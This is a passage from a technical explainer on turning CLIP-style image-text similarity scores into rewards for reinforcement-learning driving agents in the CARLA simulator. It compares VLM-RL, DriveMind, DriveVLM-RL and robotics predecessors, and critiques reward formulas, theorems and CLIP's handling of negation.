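# Language prompts from vision-language models as objectives for reinforcement-learning driving agents

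## How a driving agent learns from reward, and where language comes in

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The reward has to reflect what the designers want. For a self-driving car, engineers usually compute it from quantities such as speed, lane position and collisions. A newer approach computes part of it from language. Somebody supplies a sentence such as "the road is clear with no car accidents", a model scores how well the current scene matches it, and that score goes into the reward.

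The measurements come from vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. VLM-RL (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two human-written sentences throughout training. Two later systems, DriveMind (2025) and DriveVLM-RL (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), add a vision-language model that writes sentences for the current scene. All three systems train their agents in the CARLA simulator.

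### The learning loop at a pedestrian crossing

As a car approaches a pedestrian crossing where somebody is standing at the kerb, the driving program, or agent, receives an observation at each time step. In DriveVLM-RL the observation has three parts: a bird's-eye view, or top-down picture of the surrounding road coloured by object class; the car's current steering, throttle and speed; and the next 15 points of the planned route, two metres apart. The agent responds with an action, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering. The other sets the throttle when it is positive and the brake when it is negative, with −1 meaning full braking. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, which training adjusts.

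An observation captures only part of the state of the world. The top-down picture shows where the pedestrian is, but not whether she is about to cross or waiting for a friend. Theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

After each action the simulator advances one step and the agent receives a reward, r. Braking for the crossing might cost a little reward now, because the car slows down, and save a great deal of it a few seconds later. To compare the two, reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of a whole drive into a return:

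G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a 100-point penalty 50 steps away counts as about 60 points now. With γ = 0.9, it counts as about half a point, so the agent has almost no reason to brake early.

An episode is one run from start to finish. In both VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, an episode ends when the car hits something, strays more than 3 metres off centre, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. Otherwise, it ends after the car has driven 3,000 metres.

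Both systems learn with soft actor-critic. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced the algorithm, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) refined it later that year. It trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given situation, such as braking at half strength 20 metres from the crossing. To improve the critic, the algorithm compares its estimate with a target, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The actor then shifts towards actions with high estimated returns. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for entropy, meaning unpredictability. The agent maximises the sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H is the entropy of its choice of action and α sets the weight of that entropy, so it keeps trying different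 brake pressures until the evidence clearly favours one.

The algorithm keeps its past experience in a replay buffer. Each entry holds a situation, the action taken, the reward received and the situation that followed. The entry needs the reward because the critic's target includes it. Storing experience greatly reduces how much the agent has to drive. As Haarnoja and colleagues point out, several popular alternatives need new samples for nearly every update, whereas soft actor-critic can learn from the same braking manoeuvre many times.

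The buffer also allows language-based rewards to arrive late. Huang and colleagues let the VLM-RL agent keep driving while a separate process scores stored images in batches and writes the results back into the buffer. In DriveVLM-RL, each new entry starts with a placeholder reward, and the learner favours entries that already have a real one. This makes slow models practical to use, but a wrong score can distort the critic's training more than once because the same entry may be drawn repeatedly.

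### CARLA and its metrics

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, an open-source simulator of streets, weather, traffic and pedestrians. It began with two small towns that had 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road. Its developers have since added more maps, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six from version 0.9.15. Researchers like CARLA partly because nobody gets hurt and partly because it supplies the exact position and class of every object. DriveVLM-RL builds its bird's-eye view from those labels. An agent with that view never mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, as a real car relying on its cameras might, so its results are much better evidence about its decisions than about its perception.

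Metrics with the same name can measure different things. In their 2017 experiments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the car reached its goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. Collisions did not end the episode, so a car could crash and still succeed; the researchers reported the distance between infractions separately. On the hardest task, driving among cars and pedestrians, their reinforcement-learning agent succeeded in 7% of episodes in its training town, compared with 83% for an agent that imitated human drivers.

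In VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, the success rate is the share of ten predefined test routes on which the car reaches its destination. DriveMind also requires the car to avoid collisions. Collision rate is the share of episodes with a collision. A low collision rate doesn't by itself show good driving, because a parked car would also have one. Collision speed is the car's speed at impact. Route completion is the number of routes finished per episode during training, but in VLM-RL's tests it is an average rate between 0 and 1.

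### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

The simplest safety reward gives −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, so a car that never moves gets the maximum reward. Huang and colleagues trained an agent on such a reward for comparison with VLM-RL. The agent had the lowest collision rate of all the methods they compared, but it averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 21 centimetres per episode.

In the 2026 rerun of this baseline, in heavier and more mixed traffic, the agent did not learn to drive, but how it failed is less clear. Huang and colleagues again describe an agent that suppresses forward movement, and it covered only 14 metres per episode. But they also report an average speed of 15 km/h, at which a car covers 14 metres in under four seconds. It seems more likely that the agent set off and soon ended its episode, perhaps by leaving its lane, than that it stayed still.

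The obvious fix is to also reward progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a weighted sum of five terms that rewarded speed and distance travelled towards the goal, and penalised collision damage, driving on the sidewalk and driving in the opposite lane. Someone then has to choose the weights, which means deciding, for example, how much progress makes up for a given amount of collision damage.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used reward functions from the research literature to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine functions for which they could calculate the scores, seven gave the trip with the crash the higher score.

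They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function would score staying parked above driving. For all nine, that rate was higher than the estimated crash rate of legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still score as well as staying parked. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant, but the gap is large enough that neither caveat changes the overall result.

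Raising the crash penalty can backfire because an untrained agent crashes constantly. If the penalty is too large, standing still earns more reward than the agent's current driving, and the agent may settle on that before it has learned anything better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a more competent policy, or beginning with a small penalty and increasing it as the driving improves. In practice, all eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

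Hand-tuned rewards can still produce unsafe driving. One baseline in the VLM-RL experiments, Chen-SAC, uses a weighted sum that rewards forward speed and penalises collisions, speeding, leaving the lane and heavy steering. It was the fastest method in testing, at 21.4 km/h, but succeeded on only 8% of the routes. In the 2026 comparison it was again the fastest in training, at 25 km/h, and collided in 29% of episodes. Both sets of figures come from the group whose own method was competing, so the exact gaps are somewhat suspect. Still, a weighted sum would be expected to trade safety for speed, because a large enough reward for speed can outweigh the penalty for a crash.

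Some aspects of good driving are also hard to put into such a formula. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road. In an example from Huang and colleagues that fits the crossing, a reward term that measures distance may barely distinguish a pedestrian standing on the sidewalk from one stepping onto the road, though the two call for quite different responses. An English sentence can easily distinguish the two cases, but turning that sentence into a number takes another model.

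### How CLIP scores a sentence against a picture

The usual choice is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet together with the texts that accompanied them. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, which is simply a list of numbers. Both lists have the same length, so one can treat them as arrows in the same space and ask whether they point the same way. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, answers that question:

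cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6. CLIP's lists are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

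Training uses batches of N images and their N texts. Of the N² possible image-text pairs in a batch, only N are real. Training adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 real pairs, which gives over a billion possible pairs per batch.

CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned slowly because people can write many different captions for the same picture. They then trained CLIP to match whole texts to images, which was easier and took much less compute. As a result, CLIP can rate how well a sentence fits an image, but it can't generate text. Its text input is also limited to 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), which rules out long instructions.

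A high similarity between a camera image and "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" suggests that the image resembles pictures with similar captions. The model's training did not cover good driving, so the designer decides whether the resemblance should raise or lower the reward.

Other vision-language models take an image and a question and produce text about the image. DriveVLM-RL uses one of these models, Qwen3-VL, together with CLIP. Qwen3-VL is the prompt generator: it takes a few recent camera frames and produces a sentence describing the risk, which serves as the prompt. CLIP is the scorer, and it rates how well the current frame matches the prompt. The two can fail independently. The generator may describe a pedestrian who does not exist, and the scorer may give an accurate sentence a poor rating.

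### Three uses of language models in driving

A driving system can use a language model in several ways. The most direct is to let a vision-language model look at the road and choose a manoeuvre or control command. Huang and colleagues, relying on work from 2024, put the time for one such decision at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, while safe control of a vehicle needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 to 28 metres during one decision. Faster models will shorten this delay, but they won't by themselves prevent hallucination, in which the model describes something that isn't in the image and the car acts on it.

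A language model can also write the reward function as program code, which runs quickly and can be read by a person. Revolve does this by searching through many candidate functions with the help of human feedback. In the VLM-RL tests, an agent trained on Revolve's best published reward succeeded on 83% of the routes, so this approach is a serious rival. According to Huang and colleagues, however, such methods often assume detailed information about the environment, such as the speed and position of every nearby vehicle, which a real car may not have.

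In VLM-RL, DriveMind and DriveVLM-RL, a scorer rates each scene against sentences. The policy chooses every action, and no language model needs to answer within 100 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues could use a prompt generator that handled about one request per second because the replay buffer lets rewards arrive late. After training, they discard the generator and the scorer, and the car runs on the policy network alone. A hallucinated pedestrian therefore cannot directly cause the car to brake, but hallucinations during training can distort the reward, and the network retains whatever the policy learned from them.

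## Turning fixed prompts into a reward

The simplest language reward is CLIP's similarity score between the current image and a sentence describing the goal. If v is the embedding of the image and g is the embedding of the sentence, both rescaled to length 1, the score is their cosine similarity, which equals the dot product v · g. The agent receives this reward at every step.

A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 0.25 might be high for one sentence and low for another, and part of it usually reflects things the agent can't change, such as whether the picture shows a road. Several of the designs below address this by comparing one score with another. The earliest of these came from robotics and simulated households, where it is fairly obvious what a finished task looks like.

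### One goal sentence

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the goal with other goals. Their method, which later papers call VLM-SR, takes a list of tasks that are possible in the simulator and computes the current goal's share of the total match:

p = exp(v · g / τ) / Σᵢ exp(v · gᵢ / τ)

The sum runs over every goal on the list, including the current one. The lower the temperature τ, the more small gaps matter and the more the best match dominates. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

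Suppose the goal is to open Gmail on a simulated phone. The screen has a similarity score of 0.25 with the Gmail sentence, and 0.22 and 0.20 with two rival sentences. With τ = 0.01, p is about 0.95, so the reward is 1 if the threshold is 0.9. If a brighter screen raised all three scores by 0.05, p would stay the same, because it depends only on the differences between the scores.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents to open phone apps, and to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house. Agents trained only on this reward also improved on the simulator's own measure of success, and larger CLIP models gave more accurate rewards. But the episode ends as soon as the reward reaches 1, so the method needs tasks that finish at a definite moment, such as opening an app. Safe driving has no such moment, because a road that is clear now may not be clear at the next junction.

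*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores whole episodes. It uses S3D, a model trained on short videos of people doing everyday tasks, to turn 32 frames of an episode into one embedding. The reward is the dot product of that embedding with the embedding of a sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer", or of a demonstration video. The agent receives this reward at the last step and 0 at every earlier step.

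Video can capture movement that a still image misses, but the agent then receives only one score for everything it did. That may work for a robot arm closing a drawer. A 3,000-metre drive, though, involves many steering and braking decisions, and a single score at the end gives almost no indication of which ones were good.

When Huang and colleagues compared RoboCLIP with VLM-RL, they changed RoboCLIP so that CLIP scored each frame against the goal sentence and the agent received a reward at every step. Their driving results for "RoboCLIP" therefore reflect the plain cosine reward rather than the original RoboCLIP.

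### A goal measured against a baseline

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, added a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state. For a simulated robot the goal might be "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline "a humanoid robot". The step from the baseline to the goal should capture the kneeling, and much of the rest of the image is irrelevant to the task. With b for the baseline's embedding, their method, VLM-RM, uses this reward:

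R = 1 − ½‖α · proj(v) + (1 − α) · v − g‖²

Here proj(v) is the point closest to v on the line through b and g, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image's remaining content the formula discards.

At α = 0 the formula collapses to the plain cosine. Since v and g both have length 1, ‖v − g‖² equals 2 − 2(v · g), and the reward is v · g. At α = 1 only the image's position along the line matters. Call that position t, with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 at the goal. Then

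R = 1 − ½(1 − t)²‖g − b‖², where t = ½ + (v · g − v · b) / ‖g − b‖²

The reward rises until t reaches 1. The image affects the reward only through v · g − v · b, the difference between its matches with the two sentences, so anything that raises both matches equally has no effect. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1. This makes sense, because the line between two sentences may not capture everything relevant to a task.

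With single-sentence goals, the robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and doing the splits, but never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The researchers also tried a standard task in which a small car must climb a hill. Training failed with the default, abstract graphics but succeeded after they gave the car and the hill realistic textures. The same problem may affect driving systems that score flat-coloured bird's-eye views, which look very little like the photographs that CLIP learned from.

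To apply VLM-RM to driving, Huang and colleagues suggested "a car" as the baseline prompt and "a car is driving safely" as the goal. A kneeling robot has a recognisable shape, but it is hard to say how an image of a car driving safely should differ from an image of a car.

### A sentence for what to avoid

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, started from exactly this difficulty. There are endless ways to drive safely, so "ego is driving safely" (ego being the car that the agent controls) describes no particular picture. A collision is much easier to picture. They therefore rewarded distance from an undesired sentence:

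R = 1 − cos(v, n)

where n is the embedding of, for example, "a collision is happening".

They tested this in Highway-env, a simple simulator of multi-lane traffic in which the agent chooses lane changes and speed changes. Highway-env draws cars as coloured rectangles, so they replaced these with realistic pictures of cars for scoring and reworded the prompt as "White car collides with a blue car." They tried three kinds of input. CLIP scored still images, and S3D scored videos of the last 30 frames. For the text input, a program calculated the time to a possible collision with each nearby vehicle and wrote it into a sentence, which a language model compared with the prompt.

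For each kind of input, Ye and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded for cosine similarity to a goal sentence about driving safely. Another agent used no language and received a constant reward for each step it survived. All the agents trained in the lightest of three traffic settings. The table converts the reported percentages into successes out of 17 test runs, where success means lasting more than 30 time steps without a collision.

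| Reward | Training traffic | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, no language | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Image, avoid a collision | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Image, drive safely | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Video, avoid a collision | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| Video, drive safely | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Text, avoid a collision | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Text, drive safely | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The collision sentence never did worse than the safety sentence, as Ye and colleagues reasonably stress, but the experiment is better evidence that "drives safely" is a bad prompt than that "collides" is a good one. The agent with no language, shown in the top row, did as well as the image and video versions of LORD in the first two settings, and one run worse than the text version in the second. In the densest traffic, only the video version had a sizeable lead, and that was only five runs. The image agent with the safety sentence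 did worse than the agent with no language in every setting.

Besides the prompt, the comparison also changes the reward formula. If similarities vary between 0.2 and 0.3, the avoidance reward varies between 0.7 and 0.8. Most of that is a constant reward for each step the episode continues, with a small adjustment for what the scene looks like. The goal reward varies between 0.2 and 0.3, so errors in the score make up a much larger share of it. Some of LORD's advantage may therefore come from the 1 in the formula. Adding a constant to the goal reward would have separated this effect from that of the prompt.

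The 1 in LORD's formula matters a lot if a crash ends the episode. Suppose the similarity to the collision sentence is always 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that drives on indefinitely collects a return of 80, and a crash loses whatever remains of it. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) restates LORD's reward in an appendix as −cos(v, n), without the 1. This version ranks individual scenes identically, but driving on indefinitely now earns −20, so crashing at once is better because it stops the losses.

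The same appendix also presents altered versions of other methods. Its version of VLM-SR has no threshold. Its RoboCLIP averages a squared error over separate frames, whereas the original scores one video. Its VLM-RL omits the vehicle-state terms and uses only the language score. The original papers are a better basis for reproducing these methods.

Even with the correct formula, a collision sentence gives the agent little incentive to cover distance. In the training traffic, the LORD agents drove two-thirds to three-quarters as far as an agent whose reward included speed. When Ye and colleagues added a speed reward to the text version of LORD, the agent's distance rose from 682 to 926, but one run in 17 failed. Huang and colleagues tested LORD in CARLA without a speed reward, and the agent hardly moved.

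### A positive and a negative sentence

VLM-RL uses both kinds of sentence. Its ideal prompt describes the desired state: "the road is clear with no car accidents". (Whether CLIP can make sense of the "no" is another matter.) Its present prompt describes the hazard: "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Writing I and P for their embeddings, the language score is

S = ½ cos(v, I) − ½ cos(v, P)

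Huang and colleagues present this as a way to give the agent something to aim for as well as something to avoid. There is also a more mathematical reason to like it. With all three embeddings at length 1, the two terms combine:

S = ½ (v · I) − ½ (v · P) = ½ v · (I − P)

The score therefore depends only on how far the image points along D = I − P, the difference between the two texts. It equals the projection of the image onto D, multiplied by half the length of D. If M is the midpoint of I and P, then I = M + ½D and P = M − ½D. The image's match with M is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

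A simplified example with three numbers per embedding shows the effect. The first number measures how much something resembles a road, the second how clear the scene is, with negative values for a crash, and the third everything else, such as light and weather. Real embeddings have many more entries, and they aren't labelled this way. Let I = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and P = (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both sentences have the same road value, so it cancels when we subtract them, giving I − P = (0, 1.2, 0).

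| Image | v | Match with ideal | Match with present | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| C | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

On the ideal prompt alone, C scores higher than A (0.64 to 0.36) only because it looks more like a road. The designer cares about the clear-or-crashed scale, where A is ahead, and the pair of prompts correctly ranks A above C.

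Two of the robotics methods implicitly use the same subtraction. At α = 1, VLM-RM's reward depends on the gap between the goal's match and the baseline's match, as shown above. With a single rival sentence, VLM-SR's reward is 1 exactly when the gap between the goal's match and the rival's exceeds τ ln(β / (1 − β)), which is about 0.022 for τ = 0.01 and β = 0.9. VLM-SR's reward is a step function of the gap, VLM-RM's is a curve that peaks at the goal, and VLM-RL's is a straight line. VLM-RL's main change is that its second sentence describes an opposite state instead of giving a neutral description or naming another task.

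Cancellation removes only what the two sentences share. It leaves every difference between them, including differences the prompt writer never considered. VLM-RL's ideal prompt mentions a clear road, and its present prompt mentions two cars, so an empty street might score better than a busy one where everyone is driving well.

Cancellation also depends on equal weights. Huang and colleagues allow other weights, α for the ideal prompt and β for the present prompt, with α + β = 1, and describe a higher α as putting more emphasis on the positive goal. In terms of the midpoint, the weighted score is

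½ v · D + (α − β) v · M

A higher α doesn't change the first term, but it brings back the shared part. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, image B in the table scores 0.488 and image A stays at 0.36, though the only change from A to B is from "everything else" to "road". The researchers used 0.5 for both weights, which avoids the problem.

The score also tends to be small. Its magnitude can't exceed half the length of I − P, which shrinks as the sentences become more alike. For instance, if the two sentences have a similarity of 0.98, I − P has length 0.2 and the score must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The driving systems therefore have to rescale the score to a wider range before they use it.

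### What the proofs establish

The papers on VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL both include theorems about the paired score, but these prove less than their names suggest. According to VLM-RL's theorem, maximising the score leads to a policy that achieves desired driving and avoids undesired driving. The theorem assumes that the embeddings "accurately capture the semantic content of observations and language goals", but whether they do is the main question. Under that assumption, the theorem shows only that an agent rewarded for a higher score will seek a higher score.

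In Theorem 1 of the DriveVLM-RL paper, Huang and colleagues define one state as at least as good as another if its score is at least as high, and show that this ranking is a total preorder. This means that any two states can be compared, every state is at least as good as itself, and if state A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. They also state that the ranking is "aligned with the semantic safety specification", where the specification is the two sentences.

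The ordering claim is true, but it holds for any rule that gives each state a real number. Ranking street scenes by their number of red pixels also produces a total preorder, as does multiplying the language score by −1, which puts crashes on top. The proof uses only the fact that real numbers are ordered, so it applies equally to safe and dangerous rankings. Calling the ranking "aligned" adds nothing if the word means only that the ranking follows the score. If it means that safer states rank higher, the claim needs evidence about CLIP and traffic scenes, which an argument about ordering can't provide.

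Lemma 2 states that a pair of sentences "provides strictly greater reward discrimination" than a single goal. The lemma is wrong in an instructive way, although its supporting example is correct. In that example, two states match the ideal prompt equally well but match the present prompt differently, so a single goal gives them the same score and the pair gives them different scores.

The lemma does not cover the reverse case, where a single goal separates two images that the pair of prompts scores equally. In the table, images A and B match the ideal prompt at 0.36 and 1.00, but the pair gives both a score of 0.36. Such a tie occurs whenever a change in the image raises its match to both prompts by the same amount. Both methods lose information by reducing an image to one number, and each separates some images that the other does not.

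Scores should tie when two scenes differ only in something irrelevant, so this is no argument against using a pair of prompts. A reward that separated any two images would change with the weather. The advantage of the pair is that it ignores certain differences, which is more or less the opposite of the lemma's claim. Whether it ignores the right ones remains an open question.

Under standard assumptions about soft actor-critic, Theorem 3 guarantees that each round of training increases the policy's expected return, up to a small error. That return is measured with the system's own reward, so the guarantee would hold even if the reward were bad.

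### From language score to target speed

A language score alone isn't enough to train a car to steer, so VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL combine it with three factors computed from the vehicle's state: how close the car is to the centre of its lane, how well its heading follows the road, and how steadily it holds its position. Each of these factors lies between 0 and 1. The language score is used in a fourth factor, for speed.

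The first step stretches the score to run from 0 to 1. Scores below a lower limit count as 0, scores above an upper limit count as 1, and those in between scale evenly. DriveVLM-RL gives −0.1 and 0.2 as example limits, so the stretched score is

N = (S + 0.1) / 0.3

In DriveVLM-RL, S is the sum of two language scores. One compares the bird's-eye view with the same two fixed prompts as VLM-RL. The other uses a present prompt written for the current scene, and is 0 unless a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user in the camera image. The second step turns N into a target speed, and the third compares the car's actual speed with the target:

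target speed = N × maximum speed

speed factor = 1 − |actual speed − target speed| / maximum speed

If the last expression is negative, DriveVLM-RL sets the factor to 0. The reward for the step is normally the product of the speed factor and the three others. If the car has just had a collision or another catastrophic event, a large penalty replaces that product.

If the maximum speed is 30 km/h, for example, a score of 0.05 gives N = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, so the target is 15 km/h. If a pedestrian appears and the score falls by 0.03, N falls to 0.4 and the target to 12 km/h. In general, a shift of 0.03 moves the target by a tenth of the maximum. A car still travelling at 15 km/h is now 3 km/h too fast, so its speed factor drops from 1 to 0.9. Its reward does the same if the other factors are perfect. If the score falls to −0.1, the target is 0 and the same car's speed factor is 0.5.

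VLM-RL uses the same target-speed rule with much tighter limits, −0.03 and 0. A change of 0.03 in the score takes the target speed from zero to the maximum, so a change of 0.003 moves it by a tenth of the maximum. This makes the system ten times as sensitive to the score, including to errors in it.

The whole range between those limits lies at or below zero, and a negative score means that the image matches the collision sentence better than the clear-road sentence. In VLM-RL, a scene can therefore match "two cars have collided" slightly better than "the road is clear" and still get a target speed close to the maximum. Huang and colleagues set the limits empirically, so the range presumably reflects where scores fell during ordinary driving. Zero isn't a natural boundary between safe and dangerous scenes, and the score can be interpreted only after checking its values for the particular prompts,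 images and scorer.

Limits therefore don't transfer easily. Suppose DriveVLM-RL's fixed-prompt score stayed between −0.03 and 0 on a stretch with no vulnerable road users in sight. Its limits would convert those scores to target speeds of 23% to 33% of the maximum, so the car would drive slowly and barely respond to the scene. The actual range may well differ, because DriveVLM-RL scores bird's-eye views and VLM-RL scored images from CARLA's camera. But a designer who changes a prompt without measuring the scores again may change the car's speed by accident.

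Using the score as a speed target rewards the agent for driving at the speed that suits the scene, with no extra reward for being in a better scene. For example, a car driving at 30 km/h on a clear road, with a score of 0.2 and a target of 30 km/h, has a speed factor of exactly 1. So does a car standing still in front of a wreck, with a score of −0.1 and a target of 0.

That is a sensible objective for a driver, but Huang and colleagues' theorem about VLM-RL describes a different one. In the theorem, the agent maximises the language score itself, seeking states that resemble the ideal prompt and avoiding those that resemble the present prompt. The agent they trained maximises a small bonus for completing its task plus a multiple of the product, in which the language score only changes the target.

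A stationary car gets a speed factor of 1 − N, which is about half its maximum when the score is middling and close to its maximum when the score is very low. Stopping is correct if a real hazard causes the low score, but if the cause is a prompt that suits the scene badly, the agent learns to wait when there is no danger, at least until the rule against standing still for 90 seconds ends the episode.

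### Multiplying and adding

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors to limit the trade-offs that a weighted sum allows. Suppose a car scores 1 for speed, centring and heading but swerves so badly that its stability factor is 0.1. The average of the four factors is 0.775, which looks like decent driving, but their product is only 0.1. If any factor is 0, the product is also 0.

Products have drawbacks too. Four factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.41, so driving that is fairly good in every respect gets less than half the maximum reward. Once one factor reaches 0, improving the others doesn't raise the reward, which leaves a struggling agent with less to learn from. Multiplication keeps extreme trade-offs from increasing the reward without anyone having to tune four weights, but it still allows moderate ones. If an agent lets its centring factor slip from 1 to 0.8 while its speed factor rises from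 0.7 to 0.9, the product of the two rises from 0.7 to 0.72.

DriveMind multiplies its vehicle-state terms but adds the language score outside the product. The reward that Wasif and colleagues give for each step is

r = task reward + ρ₁ × (speed × centring × heading × stability) + ρ₂ × S + λ × cos(predicted next image, I)

S is again half the match with the ideal prompt minus half the match with the present prompt. The last term comes from a small network that predicts the next image's embedding from the current embedding and the agent's action. The reward is higher if this prediction resembles the ideal prompt. This term doesn't subtract a match with the present prompt, so the shared content that cancels in S remains. The weights limit its effect because ρ₁ is much larger than ρ₂, and ρ₂ is much larger than λ.

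DriveMind's description of how it computes S for prompts written during training is inconsistent. In the main text, these prompts share an embedding space with the images. In the appendix, an image embedding has 2,048 numbers, while the embedding of a newly written prompt has 512 and comes from a different model's text encoder. A dot product needs vectors of equal length, so one of the two descriptions must be incomplete or wrong.

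DriveMind adds the score to the reward, so its agent gets more reward in a scene that resembles the ideal prompt, whatever its speed. How much more depends on the score's weight. If ρ₁ is 1 and ρ₂ is 0.1, a fall in the score from 0.05 to −0.1 reduces the DriveMind agent's reward by 0.015 per step. The same fall reduces the DriveVLM-RL agent's reward by up to 0.5 if the agent keeps driving at half the maximum speed. However, one bad score won't stop the car in DriveMind, but it might in DriveVLM-RL by setting the wrong target speed.

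Wasif and colleagues describe the product as a "hard safety veto" and state that there is no positive reward unless the car satisfies every safety-critical factor. In their formula, however, the veto covers only one term of the reward. If the car leaves its lane and the centring factor falls to 0, the product becomes 0 but the other terms remain. They report an average language score of 0.130 in CARLA's Town 2, which at a weight of 0.1 would leave the agent with 0.013 for a step spent entirely out of its lane. This reward is small, and ending the episode at 3 metres off centre limits it further.

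A larger gap is that the veto's factors (speed, centring, heading and stability) all describe the agent's own car. A car can hold its lane perfectly, with a steady speed and the right heading, while a pedestrian steps out in front of it. In VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, the pedestrian can affect the reward before an impact only by changing the language score and therefore the target speed. In DriveMind, as the formula stands, the pedestrian affects the reward mainly through the terms with small weights, unless the speed factor's target already allows for her. Either way, the agent gets a warning only if CLIP scores the scene differently when she steps off the kerb.

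## Which wordings an image-text model can and cannot score

A prompt is useful only if CLIP's score separates scenes that fit it from scenes that contradict it. VLM-RL uses "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". A designer might also try "no collisions occur" or "the car is about to crash". CLIP does not reliably distinguish several of these sentences from their opposites, although people can do so easily, and the reason depends on the sentence.

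### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a negating word, such as the "no" in "no collisions occur", affects the score. Its benchmark, NegBench, has 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model gets an image and four captions, and its answer is the caption with the highest similarity to the image. Some captions affirm that something is present ("this image includes a dog"), some deny it ("this image does not include a cat"), and some do both.

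Guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP was right 39% of the time on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and none of the other general-purpose models did better on any collection. The average combines very different results for affirmative and negative captions. On a second collection, VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative.

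A model confused by negation would score about 25%, so confusion alone doesn't explain a score of 3%. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct caption is "this image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "this image does not include a dog". If "not" barely affects the score, the wrong caption scores higher because the photograph contains a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. They also compared CLIP's text embeddings for 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings about the same object. The two groups overlapped, whereas a text-only model separated them clearly.

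The medical part of the benchmark comes closest to testing a prompt like "no collisions occur". Two models specialised in medical images had to choose between "this image shows lung opacity" and "this image does not show lung opacity". Accuracy was 16 percentage points lower for one model and 33 points lower for the other than when they chose between two positively stated conditions.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested versions of CLIP with 86 million to 632 million parameters and found that larger models did no better. VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL use a still larger version, ViT-bigG-14, which was not in that test. It may behave differently, but the trend gives no reason to expect that.

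Extra training on tens of millions of captions that mention absent objects helps somewhat, raising CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39% to 54%. ConCLIP, an earlier model also trained on negation, produces almost identical embeddings for negated captions whatever object they name, so it would score "no collisions" and "no pedestrians" as practically the same prompt.

Alhamoud and colleagues mainly blame the training captions, which rarely mention what is missing from a picture. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that more data won't be enough, because the problem also lies in how these models compare images with text. Researchers are still proposing fixes, including *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) and *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026). Models that write text also have trouble with negation. In *NegVQA* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions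 and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals.

### What a weak "no" does to a pair of prompts

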